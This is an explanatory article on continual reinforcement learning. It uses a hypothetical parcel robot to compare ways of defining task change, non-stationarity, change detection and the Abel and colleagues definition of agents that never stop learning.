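# Continual reinforcement learning and the problem of defining a task change for safe adaptation

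## What does it mean for a learning agent's task to change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical score. The agent is the part of the program that makes the choices, and the environment is whatever the agent acts on. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a speed reading, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, a single number that is higher when things go well. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions given what it has observed so far. Learning means changing the policy so that it earns more reward in the long run.

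The usual measure of the long run is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, write the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its weight to about a third.

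To work out which policy is best, theorists need a model of the environment. The standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a set of transition probabilities:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \Pr(S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_t = s, A_t = a)$$

The function $p$ gives the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The function also does not change over time, so taking the same action in the same state always gives the same probabilities for the next state.

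An MDP assumes that the agent can see the state. Real machines have only sensors, which give partial or noisy evidence of it. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) keeps the states and their transition probabilities, hides the states from the agent, and adds an observation probability $x(o \mid s)$, the chance of observing $o$ when the true state is $s$. The agent then has to act on a belief about the state, which it builds from its history. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that data from a POMDP can look non-stationary, as if the rule behind them varied over time, even when the hidden dynamics never change.

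Khetarpal and colleagues define a task as one stationary MDP, with fixed transition probabilities and rewards. Much of reinforcement learning's success has come where these hardly change. Gazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then raced it without further learning, which worked in part because the game's physics stayed the same between races. Continual reinforcement learning instead deals with problems where "the best agents never stop learning", a phrase that *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) quotes as the definition.

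### One odd reading, four causes

A hypothetical wheeled robot carries parcels across a depot yard. Over several months, it has learned a world model, which predicts the next observations from the current ones and the chosen action. For the usual motor command, the model predicts a ground speed of 1.0 metre per second, but one December morning the speed sensor reads 0.7. The difference of 0.3 metres per second between the predicted and measured speeds is the prediction residual.

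The robot's first speed reading of 0.7, instead of the usual 1.0, could have several causes, and the sensible response depends on which one it is. A wheel may have hit a bump. The yard may have iced over and will stay icy until spring, so the wheels slip and the robot moves more slowly than they turn. A motor may have worn, so the same command gives less push. Or the speed sensor may be failing while the robot still moves at 1.0.

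| Cause | Does it last? | Is it a fault? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | No | No | Ignore the reading |
| Icy floor | All winter | No | Learn to drive on ice |
| Worn motor | Until repair | Yes | Learn to drive with it, or repair it |
| Failing speed sensor | Until repair | Yes | Reject the data and raise an alarm |

The bump in the floor is the easy case. The robot should keep its model, because the model will still predict the next metre of floor correctly. If the robot revised its model after every bump, it would never have a steady one.

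Driving on ice is worth learning, and robots can gather the information they need to learn it. In *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*, Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026) drove a small robot back and forth over five floors and compared the speed of its wheels with the speed of its body. The body took longest to catch up with the wheels on a soapy floor and least time on carpet. A simple classifier identified the floor from the pattern of the mismatch with a balanced accuracy of 97.1 percent (its accuracy on each floor, averaged). However, this required repeated accelerations and reversals rather than a single odd reading, as well as a second measurement of speed that came partly from motion-capture cameras, which few depots have.

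A worn motor needs more thought because it is still worth using. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint of a simulated robot a health value between 0 and 1 and multiply the policy's command by it, so a joint at 0.6 carries out 60 percent of the command. A second network estimates these values from the last ten steps of commands and observations, and the policy takes the estimate as an extra input. On flat ground with weakened joints, a simulated two-legged robot called Cassie earned a mean return of 14.89 with a policy trained on healthy joints. Training on weakened joints raised the return to only 16.86 without the health estimate, but to 52.14 with it. Most of the gain therefore came from estimating which joint was weak and by how much. The simulator supplied the true health values during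 training, which a real robot could not do.

Real motors weaken in use, even when they don't break. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) describe robot arms whose motors heat up and whose supply voltage sags under load, so that the same command produces a weaker or later motion. They also cite the developers of OpenVLA-OFT, a large model for controlling robots, who saw success on two-armed tasks drop sharply between training and a retest some weeks later and attributed the drop to wear in a few joints. Sagar and Senanayake keep the policy fixed and adjust its commands before they reach the motors, using the temperature, current and voltage readings that most servo motors already provide. On a physical arm with heated motors, this raised success by 10 to 15 percent. In a simulated test where the motors weakened differently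 from what the correction assumed, success rose from 25.6 to 31.8 percent. A simple formula that inverted the assumed weakening reached 30.6 percent, so the learned part of the correction added little there.

The engineering paper *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila, 2025) gives more direct advice about the speed sensor. It models faults in the speed sensors of a four-wheeled hydraulic machine of about 6,500 kilograms separately from faults in its drives. A sensor that sticks at one value or stops sending a signal gives no information about the wheel. The machine may carry on if the fault is brief, but if it persists, operators must stop the machine and repair it.

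### Why "shift or fault?" is the wrong question

Whether a surprise comes from a fault or from a change in the world does not settle whether the agent should learn from it. The worn motor is a fault, but the robot may do well to learn to work around it, at least until someone can replace it. Engineers' usage allows for this. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) treats a fault as a state in which a system may still do its job, but less well, and uses "failure" for the event after which it cannot.

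The two categories can also overlap. A shift is a lasting change in the rule that generates the agent's observations or rewards, and a motor that wears out overnight causes one. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists a quick equipment failure as an example of sudden change, alongside unforeseen weather and the effect of COVID-19 on shoppers. In the standard reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto advise counting a robot's motors and sensing hardware as part of the environment, so ice, a worn motor and a failing sensor are all changes in the environment.

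With a worn motor, the robot's speed reading of 0.7 metres per second is true, and a model that learns this will predict correctly tomorrow. But if the sensor has begun to report only 70 percent of the true speed, a robot that learns to push harder until the reading is back at 1.0 will cross the yard at about 1.4. In a POMDP, ice and wear change the transition probabilities $p$, while the failing sensor changes the observation probabilities $x$, but the agent sees only $o$. Shahna and colleagues use one formula for both kinds of fault, in which a weak drive scales down the command and a weak sensor scales down the reading, each by an unknown factor.

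Even the rule about sensors has exceptions. A sensor that consistently reads 30 percent low still carries information, so the robot can correct its readings once someone has established the factor, which isn't possible with a stuck sensor.

### Words for change, and for noticing it

The bump's reading is an outlier, an isolated reading that is very unlikely under the current rule and gives no information about later ones. Researchers who study learning from streams of data distinguish outliers from change. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) does not count one-off deviations as change, and *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) contrasts sporadic anomalies with structural changes that can leave a learned model unfit for use.

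If the yard freezes overnight, the shift is sudden, and the moment it begins is the change point. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* assumes that its agents are given the change points, since otherwise the experiments would partly measure how well a separate component identified the task. This is a fair way to compare learning methods, but the depot robot isn't given the change points.

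A gradual shift is called drift, though the data-stream literature also uses "concept drift" for sudden changes. Tyres that lose a little grip each week are an example. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) argues that work on continual reinforcement learning usually models change as a sequence of separate tasks with abrupt switches, and instead lets a hidden quantity in the environment vary slowly, for instance along a noisy sine wave. Drift can also be a mixture of old and new conditions in which the new one becomes more common. In November, for example, the yard may be icy on one morning in ten, then one in three, then every day. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that the earliest readings from the new condition are then easy to mistake for random noise. Some shifts recur, such as the arrival of winter.

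Statisticians have known for decades that the newest reading alone is not enough to identify the type of change. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, distinguish, among other disturbances, a one-shot effect, a permanent step, and a temporary change that dies away, as when a hot motor cools off again. When the disturbance falls on the last observation, their estimate of its size is the same for every type, and they conclude that the types are "impossible to empirically distinguish" at that point. IMSL's *TS_OUTLIER_IDENTIFICATION*, a library routine that implements their method, gives this case a separate label, "Unable to Identify".

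So the robot has to decide how many more readings to wait for. An alarm when nothing has changed is a false alarm, and the time from a real change to the alarm is the detection delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows how the two trade off, using a simulated stream of noisy readings whose average rises at reading 500 by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. A standard detector, which adds up evidence of change until the total crosses a threshold, raised the alarm 60 readings after the change. Halving the threshold would have brought that alarm sooner, but it would also have set off a false one at reading 112. Sixty readings take two months for a sensor that reports daily and one second for a sensor that reports sixty times a second. The robot's sensor is fast, but even a one-second delay can be long enough for a loaded robot to slide on ice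 into a wall.

Suppose the robot gets all this right and spends the winter learning to drive on ice. In April the yard is dry, but the robot still creeps along as if on ice, because the new learning has overwritten the old. This loss of skill on an earlier task is called catastrophic forgetting. Cossu and colleagues describe a dilemma between stability and plasticity, because a model that changes easily forgets what it learned, while one that holds on to everything cannot learn anything new. They add that some forgetting is desirable when the new situation permanently contradicts the old one. For example, the robot doesn't need to remember how to drive with a motor it no longer has.

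### Two opposite errors

The robot can go wrong by learning from bad data or by failing to learn from a changed world. The failing sensor is the clearest example of the first error, because each reading the robot learns from makes its policy worse while the numbers on its display seem to improve. The second error occurs if the robot's software discards every reading far from its prediction. It will then discard the readings caused by ice until spring, so its model will keep predicting a dry yard and the robot will keep braking too late. Either error can do damage, and a stricter filter on incoming data makes the robot less likely to learn from bad data but more likely to miss a real change.

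A task change also affects how useful old data are. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt by consulting a record of past experience, without changing their internal parameters. In a fixed task, a longer record usually provides more evidence. After a change, an old stretch of driving may still be useful, or it may be obsolete or misleading. It may also become useful again if the old conditions return, as the robot's data from last winter do in December after being useless in July.

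The two errors overlap with false alarms and detection delays but are not the same. A robot that is slow to notice the ice fails to learn from it until it detects the change. But an alarm indicates only that the readings have changed. If the speed sensor fails, a detector can correctly raise the alarm at once, and the robot can still make the mistake of retraining itself on the sensor's output.

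## How is continual reinforcement learning formally defined?

Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of continual reinforcement learning, but the field has no consensus on one (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025, *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*). The definitions differ in how much they assume about the world and in whether they use the idea of a task.

### A stream of experience without states

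The idea goes back to Ring's 1994 doctoral dissertation, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, which describes continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind". *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning* (Ring, 2005) gives a mathematical version, in which the agent's experience is a sequence of moments, each made up of an observation, a reward and an action. For the depot robot, a moment might be a speed reading, a reward for progress across the yard and a motor command. The sequence so far is the history $h$.

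Ring's framework has no states and no fixed transition probabilities. In their place is a probability distribution $D(\xi \mid h, \pi)$ over possible futures $\xi$, given the history $h$ and the policy $\pi$ that the agent follows from now on. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\pi^*_t = \arg\max_{\pi} \int D(\xi \mid h, \pi)\, R(\xi, t)\, d\xi$$

$R(\xi, t)$ is the discounted reward along one possible future. The formula averages this over all futures, weighted by how likely each one is. The best policy has a subscript $t$ because it may change as the history grows.

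Ring gave up the MDP because it is poorly suited to change. A small change in one reward can alter the long-run value of many states, and regular changes in how states lead to one another are hard to express with fixed states. Ring's framework still assumes some regularity, since nobody can learn from a past that has no relation to the future. But because the agent constantly rebuilds its model and its short-term objectives may change at any moment, Ring concedes that the notion of a learning task is "greatly challenged" and suggests treating the task as potentially new at every time step. This would make every metre of dry floor a new task, just like the icy yard.

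### An environment whose parts vary with time

Khetarpal and colleagues keep the states and let everything else move. Their general problem is a POMDP in which every component may depend on the time $t$:

$$\mathcal{M}_t = \langle \mathcal{S}_t, \mathcal{A}_t, p_t, r_t, \mathcal{O}_t, x_t \rangle$$

These are, in order, the set of states, the set of actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function, the set of observations and the observation function. Ice changes $p$ and a failing sensor changes $x$, but the rewards and the actions can now vary too. For example, $r$ changes if the depot's manager decides that fragile parcels must travel slowly, and $\mathcal{A}$ changes if the robot loses its reverse gear.

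This allows any change whatever, which is too much. Khetarpal and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily non-stationary environment gives an agent no consistent signal to learn from, so the problem becomes vacuous unless someone restricts how the components vary. One common restriction, Lipschitz continuity, limits the speed of change:

$$|f(i,t) - f(i,t')| < C\,|t - t'|$$

Here $f$ is any component that varies, $i$ is its input and $C$ is a constant. If the grip of the robot's tyres runs from 0 to 1 and $C$ is 0.01 per day, grip can change by less than 0.07 in a week. That limit suits slow wear, but when the yard freezes overnight, grip changes faster than the limit allows unless $C$ is much larger. With a larger $C$, the agent can rule out fewer changes in advance.

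The other common restriction is that the components are piecewise constant, meaning that one function holds until time $t_0$, another until $t_1$, and so on. Each piece is then a task, in the sense of one stationary MDP, and each boundary is a change point. The definition sets no minimum length for a piece, and Khetarpal and colleagues accept the extreme case in which no task lasts longer than a single step. A bump in the floor could therefore be described as either a very short task or a rare event within the dry-yard task.

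Khetarpal and colleagues classify the many existing versions of the problem by two properties. The scope of non-stationarity is the set of components that differ between any two times, however slightly. The driver is the assumed cause of the change. A passive driver, such as frost, occurs regardless of what the robot does. An active driver, such as tyre wear, results from the robot's own driving. A hybrid driver combines the two, as when both frost and the robot's wheels roughen the same patch of floor. A stationary driver applies when the expected value of each component stays the same over time. This includes multi-task learning, in which the tasks come from a fixed distribution.

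Older formulations are special cases that can be described by their scope and driver. In a hidden-mode MDP, for instance, the environment moves between a few unseen settings regardless of the agent's actions, so the scope is at most $p$ and $r$ and the driver is at most passive. In an active Markov game, other agents also learn and respond to this agent's actions, so any driver may apply.

The taxonomy is a good way to describe a change, but it does not determine whether an agent should adapt. A robot should learn from ice, which changes $p$, and reject data from a failing sensor, which changes $x$. But remounting the robot's camera at a new angle also changes $x$, and the robot should learn the new view. The labels also depend on how the state is defined, since adding time to the hidden state turns a non-stationary MDP into a POMDP in which nothing changes.

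### Agents that never stop switching

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) describes a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which "the best agents never stop learning." The formal definition takes several steps.

The first ingredients are a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$. A history is any finite sequence of action and observation pairs, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all histories. The environment $e$ and the agent $\lambda$ are both functions:

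$$e: \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O}), \qquad \lambda: \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$$

The symbol $\Delta$ stands for probability distributions. The environment maps the history and the agent's latest action to a probability for each possible next observation. The agent maps the history to a probability for each possible action. Special cases include MDPs, POMDPs, and environments that depend on the time step, since the length of the history gives the time step.

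An agent in this sense is a single fixed function $\lambda$ that already includes its own learning. For example, a robot that learns to drive on ice returns one motor command for a reading of 0.7 after a dry autumn and another for the same reading after a month of frost. Because $\lambda$ stays the same even while the robot learns, Abel and colleagues need another way to say that an agent has stopped learning. They describe the agent as if it were choosing among simpler agents.

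They call the simpler agents a basis, written $\Lambda_B$, which can be any non-empty set of agents. Suppose that the robot's basis has two members, one that always drives briskly and one that always drives gently. A learning rule $\sigma$ picks a member of the basis for each history. The basis generates a set of agents $\Lambda$ in environment $e$ if

$$\forall \lambda \in \Lambda\;\; \exists \sigma \in \Sigma\;\; \forall h \in \bar{\mathcal{H}}: \quad \lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$$

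$\Sigma$ is a set of learning rules, and $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ contains the histories that have some chance of occurring when $\lambda$ acts in $e$. $\sigma(h)$ is the base agent that rule $\sigma$ picks given history $h$, and $\sigma(h)(h)$ is what that base agent does. For every agent in the set, some learning rule reproduces its behaviour exactly by switching between base agents. With a neural network, each setting of the weights can be a base agent, and gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting weights, is a learning rule.

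Abel and colleagues prove that every agent $\lambda$ has infinitely many bases that generate it without containing it. They first number the possible histories. One base agent copies $\lambda$ on the even-numbered histories and does something different on the odd ones, and a second does the reverse. A rule that always picks whichever one is currently copying $\lambda$ reproduces $\lambda$. Bases with three, four or more members work the same way. These bases are artificial, but they show that any agent can be described as searching, even one that always does the same thing.

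The next step says what it means for the search to end. An agent sometimes reaches a basis if there are a possible history $h$ and a base agent $\lambda_B$ for which

$$\lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh') \quad \text{for every } h' \text{ that can follow } h$$

Here $hh'$ is the history $h$ followed by the further experience $h'$. Once $h$ has happened, the agent behaves like one fixed base agent for ever, whatever happens next. If no such history exists, the agent never reaches the basis. This condition is strict, because a robot that would keep learning in almost every possible history, but would freeze its policy after one particular week of experience, still counts as sometimes reaching the basis.

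A continual learning agent, relative to a basis, is one that the basis generates and that never reaches it. To get from agents to problems, Abel and colleagues add a performance measure $v$, such as average reward per step, and collect the best agents into a set:

$$\Lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} v(\lambda, e)$$

The tuple $(e, v, \Lambda, \Lambda_B)$ is a continual reinforcement learning problem if $\Lambda_B$ is a proper subset of $\Lambda$ that generates $\Lambda$, and no agent in $\Lambda^*$ ever reaches $\Lambda_B$.

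Suppose the robot's camera shows whether there is ice, and that brisk driving earns the most reward on dry ground and gentle driving earns the most on ice. If the yard freezes and thaws forever, every best agent keeps switching between the two base agents, so the problem is continual. If the yard freezes once and stays frozen, the best agent switches once and then drives gently forever, so the problem is not continual, even though the shift is large and lasting.

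The same thing happens in an example that Abel and colleagues take from supervised learning, where the agent labels a stream of objects and earns +1 for each correct label and −1 for each wrong one. The base agents are fixed classifiers. However much the mix of objects drifts, the problem is continual only if no fixed classifier is optimal throughout, for instance because the correct labels themselves keep changing.

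The condition also requires an agent to keep learning forever but sets no minimum speed. A robot that revises its policy once a century forever is therefore a continual learner, while one that learns very well for fifty years and then stops is not. Abel and colleagues mention looser versions, in which an agent counts as having stopped if it stays close to a base agent or does so with high probability.

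### An experiment with ten hidden MDPs

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small grid world that has ten underlying MDPs. The MDPs have the same squares and moves but different walls and rewarding squares, so each has its own best policy. At every step, the environment switches to another MDP with probability 0.001, so each one lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent sees which square it is on but not which MDP is active.

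Each base agent is a policy with a table of scores $Q(o,a)$ for taking action $a$ on square $o$. It takes a random action 15 percent of the time (the exploration rate) and otherwise takes the action with the highest score. No fixed table suits all ten MDPs, so the policy that is best now will stop being best after a switch. Every best agent therefore has to keep changing its table, which makes the problem continual relative to this basis.

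The two agents in the experiment both use Q-learning, a standard method that corrects a score after each step:

$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha \big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a) \big]$$

The bracket is the difference between the agent's new estimate of the action's score (the reward $r$ plus the discounted best score on the next square $o'$) and the old score. The step size $\alpha$ is the fraction of that difference added to the old score. One agent keeps $\alpha$ at 0.1, so each correction retains 90 percent of the old score, and after 22 corrections less than a tenth of the original is left. The other agent gradually reduces $\alpha$ to zero. Once its step size has fallen to 0.001, 22 corrections leave about 98 percent of the old score.

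Averaged over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward per step than the one that stopped learning. Abel and colleagues call the conclusion "unsurprising", and it follows almost directly from the design, because one agent stops learning while the environment keeps changing. The experiment shows that the definition picks out a setting where it helps to never stop learning, but it doesn't test how best to keep learning. The ten MDPs recur, so an agent that recognised a familiar one and reloaded an old table might well have beaten both agents.

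The grid world also has no faults, so each observation is the agent's true square and the agent never has a reason to reject data. A constant step size gives every reading the same weight, whatever its cause, so with one the depot robot would adapt to a failing sensor's output as readily as to the effects of ice.

### How the choice of basis changes the answer

Suppose the yard freezes and thaws forever, and the robot's basis gains a third agent, which drives gently when the camera image shows ice and briskly when it does not. This agent is as good as any, so a best agent can settle on it at the first step and never switch again. The problem is no longer continual, although the yard, the rewards and the robot's behaviour have not changed.

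Theorem 4.1 of Abel and colleagues shows that this is possible for nearly every continual problem. The proof adds all the optimal agents to the basis. The larger basis still generates $\Lambda$, because rules can still switch among the old members to produce every agent they produced before. Each optimal agent now reaches the basis, because it is itself a base agent and matches itself forever. The only exception is when $\Lambda$ contains only the old basis and the optimal agents, because the enlarged basis would then be all of $\Lambda$, which the definition rules out.

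Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, adopt the definition and state that changing the set of policies or the learning rule can turn a learner or a problem from continual to non-continual. Their example is a network of 32 units with 64 adjustable weights. The network settles on one setting of the weights if its training method eventually sets the step size to zero, but not if the method learns its own step size and never lets it fall to zero.

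Abel and colleagues give two replies to the objection that a definition this flexible is empty. They conjecture that any definition involving "learning" and "convergence" must rest on some arbitrary reference object. More importantly, they argue that memory and computing power constrain the choice in practice. A designer picks a network that the hardware can run, the network's possible weights form the basis, and a workable method such as gradient descent serves as the learning rule.

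The reply about computing limits has two weaknesses. If $\Lambda$ contains only agents the hardware can run, the hardware can also run the agents that the proof of Theorem 4.1 adds to the basis, because they come from $\Lambda$. The limits therefore give no reason to exclude them. A memory budget restricts the size of the whole agent, but it doesn't determine which part is the base agent and which part is the learning rule that switches it.

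Designers usually draw that line around the weights, which is natural for a network trained by gradient descent but less so for agents that adapt by consulting a record of recent experience while their weights stay fixed. If a base agent is a network together with its record, such an agent stopped learning when its training ended, but if a base agent is only a mapping from the current observation to an action, the same agent may keep switching between base agents for as long as it runs. Behdin and colleagues allow that this kind of adaptation can in principle count as a continual learning rule. They also accept periodic retraining as a learning rule, but hold that it matters whether the agent or its human engineers decide when to retrain. Whether a robot that gets new weights every autumn is a continual learner therefore depends on whether the engineers count as part of the agent.

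In an appendix, Abel and colleagues suggest another way to narrow the choice, which is to prefer the smallest basis that can generate the agents of interest. One of their examples includes an agent that always takes action $a_0$, one that always takes $a_1$ and one that alternates. The smallest basis that generates these has two agents. It could consist of "always $a_0$" and "always $a_1$", and relative to that pair the alternating agent never stops switching. But two alternating agents, one starting with each action, can also generate all three, since at every step one of them takes $a_0$ and the other takes $a_1$. Relative to this pair, the alternating agent has settled from the start. Because both bases are as small as possible, preferring the smallest basis doesn't determine whether the alternating agent counts as one that keeps switching.

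Computing limits matter to continual learning for a different reason. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) argues that they can make perpetual adaptation worthwhile even in a stationary environment, because the agent cannot hold all the information it would need to act well everywhere. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats the agent as a small machine simulated inside a universal computer, so that being part of its environment limits it whatever its capacity. Both papers give good reason to expect that real agents will fall short of the best conceivable policy, but someone still has to decide how to divide an agent into a base and a rule.

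Once a designer has made that decision, the definition makes "Should these weights ever freeze?" a clear question, with an answer for a given environment and performance measure. That answer depends on the design as well as the environment.

Abel and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide, for every environment, agent and basis, whether the agent reaches the basis. In their proof, the environment shows the steps of a computer program one at a time. The agent outputs "not yet" until the program halts and "halted" from then on, and the basis contains a single agent that always outputs "halted". The first agent reaches the basis exactly when the program halts, so a general test for reaching would also be a general test for halting. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such test exists. Some cases can still be easy to decide. For example, an engineer who sets the step size to zero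 after a million steps knows that the weights have stopped changing. But watching an agent for any finite time is not enough, because an agent whose behavior has stayed the same for a year may still change tomorrow.

### Four inherited foundations

Bowling and Elelimy argue more generally that researchers have carried over four habits from ordinary reinforcement learning that work against the aims of continual reinforcement learning. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) develop the argument and add an experiment in a longer version with the same title.

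| Inherited foundation | Objection | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| MDPs and their usual assumptions | Real agents cannot return to earlier states | A history process, with almost no assumptions about the environment |
| Optimal policies as the goal | A fixed optimum would be the end of learning | The agent's behaviour as it responds to experience |
| Expected sum of rewards as the measure | Estimating it requires fresh starts | Regret judged in the situations the agent actually meets |
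| Episodic benchmarks | They suit agents that learn and then stop | Environments with no resets and no obvious state |

The four support one another. Seeking an optimal policy requires a formalism in which one exists, which leads back to the MDP, and benchmarks with restarts make such policies easy to find and score. Bowling and Elelimy argue that replacing MDPs with POMDPs would not help, because they object to assumptions that come with both, above all that an agent can return to an earlier situation. A robot that has dropped a parcel down a drain, for example, cannot go back and try the delivery again.

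The history process is the same kind of function from histories and actions to observations that Abel and colleagues use. The new element is the measure. Regret is the reward an agent loses relative to some comparison, and here the comparison is with a deviation $\phi$, a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as always braking a little earlier. The deviation regret over $T$ steps is

$$\rho_T(\phi, \lambda, e) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \phi(\sigma), h_{t-1}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \sigma, h_{t-1}\big] \Big)$$

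$G_t$ is the discounted reward over a fixed number of steps from step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history the agent experienced before step $t$. At each step, the formula compares the expected $G_t$ if the agent applied the deviation from then on with the expected $G_t$ under its own learning rule $\sigma$. An agent does well if the average gap shrinks to zero for every deviation considered.

Elelimy and colleagues illustrate the difference between deviation regret and ordinary regret with a two-state environment. Staying put gives a reward of 1 per step in state 1 and 2 per step in state 2, switching states gives a reward of −10, and the discount factor is 0.5. An agent that always stays in state 2 has a return of 4. An agent in state 1 can get a return of 2 by staying there, or −8 by switching to state 2 and staying there. Ordinary regret compares its return with the 4 it could have had if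 it had never left state 2. Deviation regret compares its return only with the best it can get from state 1, which is the 2 from staying. If the discount factor is above about 0.92, switching back gives a higher return than staying, so an agent that stays in state 1 incurs deviation regret.

Elelimy and colleagues took Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot that researchers normally train in short episodes, and turned it into one continuing task. They trained ten agents for 50 million steps with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. All ten learned for a while and then failed, the last by about 20 million steps. The researchers then compared saved copies of each agent's network and estimated that the best copy would almost always have earned more reward from the situations the failing agent met. So each agent once had a policy that would have avoided the failure, and lost it although the task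 never changed. The researchers picked the best copy in hindsight, so the result does not show that an agent could have known at the time which copy to go back to.

The measure has limits, some of which Elelimy and colleagues acknowledge. It cannot rank two agents, because each is judged in the situations its own choices led to, and an agent in an easy situation may have less regret than a more skilful one facing a hard problem. The researchers prove that an agent can estimate its deviation regret from its own experience if it takes every action with at least some minimum probability at every step, but a loaded robot has good reasons never to try some of its actions. The estimate also reweights past rewards, and the bound on those weights grows very fast. With a minimum probability of 0.1 and a horizon of ten steps, a single weight could be as large as ten billion.

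The break with tradition is less complete than the list of four suggests. Deviation regret still adds up discounted rewards, but it changes the starting point and the comparison. Bowling and Elelimy say that the set of policies available to the agent is a choice of agent basis, so the dependence on a basis remains. They also treat the new history created at every step as a new "world", which is close to Ring's view that the task may be new at every moment.

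### A definition without tasks

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, describe the definition of Abel and colleagues as broader than the setting they want to study, and add conditions to it. Their agent learns throughout a single lifetime without resets, within stated limits on memory and computing. It gets no task labels and no signal when a task ends, so if it divides its experience into tasks, it must do so from its own history. They also point out that if someone resets part of the environment without telling the agent, stable rules can look inconsistent, as when a supply the agent has used up reappears. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent meets all ten of the properties they think desirable.

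Later work by Abel and others includes changes to the environment. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, use that newer framework, in which each of a set of interventions turns a base environment into another environment. They assume that the interventions produce "meaningful continual learning scenarios", and so take for granted the distinction the depot robot needs between changes that matter for learning and changes that do not.

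The 2023 definition consists of an environment, a performance measure, a set of agents and a basis, with no such interventions. The environment $e$ is one fixed function of the history, and it includes the dry autumn, the first frost, the worn motor and the failing sensor. Lasting change is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a problem continual. The yard that freezes once and for all shows that it isn't sufficient. To show that it isn't necessary, Behdin and colleagues cite earlier work by Sutton and others in which an agent that kept adjusting did better than one that converged, even though the environment was stationary, because its observations did not reveal the full state.

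The definition does not distinguish good data from bad data either. Abel and colleagues make the reward a function of actions and observations, so it depends on the sensor readings. If the robot earns the most reward when its speed reading is close to 1.0, and the failing sensor reads low, then the best agents under the definition are those that drive too fast. Behdin and colleagues avoid this case by limiting their argument to deployments where the reward signal exists and can be trusted. Under this definition, a designer could prove that the depot robot must never stop learning without specifying a task or a change of task, and the proof would not establish whether the robot should learn from this morning's reading of 0.7.

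## Is a task change a fact about the world or about the agent's view of it?

Under Abel and colleagues' definition, the depot robot's environment is one fixed function that already includes every frost and breakdown. Theorists can also describe the more familiar setting, in which tasks alternate, as a fixed environment by adding the active task to the hidden state. An apparent change in the rules then becomes a change of state under fixed rules.

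### A switching world with fixed rules

Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, give the construction for an environment that moves at random among a few hidden modes, each of them an ordinary MDP. Their example is a lift system with a morning rush hour, an evening rush hour and quieter periods. The controller can see where the lifts are and who has called one, but it has to infer the mode. To turn this into a single POMDP, they pair each mode $m$ with each visible state $s$ and treat the pair as one hidden state:

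$$\Pr\big((n,s') \mid (m,s), a\big) = X_{mn}\, Y_m(s,a,s')$$

$X_{mn}$ is the probability of switching from mode $m$ to mode $n$, and $Y_m$ contains the transition probabilities within mode $m$. Neither depends on time, so the combined rule doesn't either.

Suppose that the depot yard has two tasks, A when it is dry and B when it is icy, and that at each step it switches from one to the other with probability 0.001. The robot starts out certain of A. It then gets a run of low speed readings, each 9 times likelier under B than under A. If $b$ is the probability of B after the last reading, the robot first allows for a switch and then weighs the new reading:

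$$\bar b = 0.999\,b + 0.001\,(1-b), \qquad \text{new odds for B} = 9 \times \frac{\bar b}{1-\bar b}$$

| Low readings so far | Odds for B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 88% |

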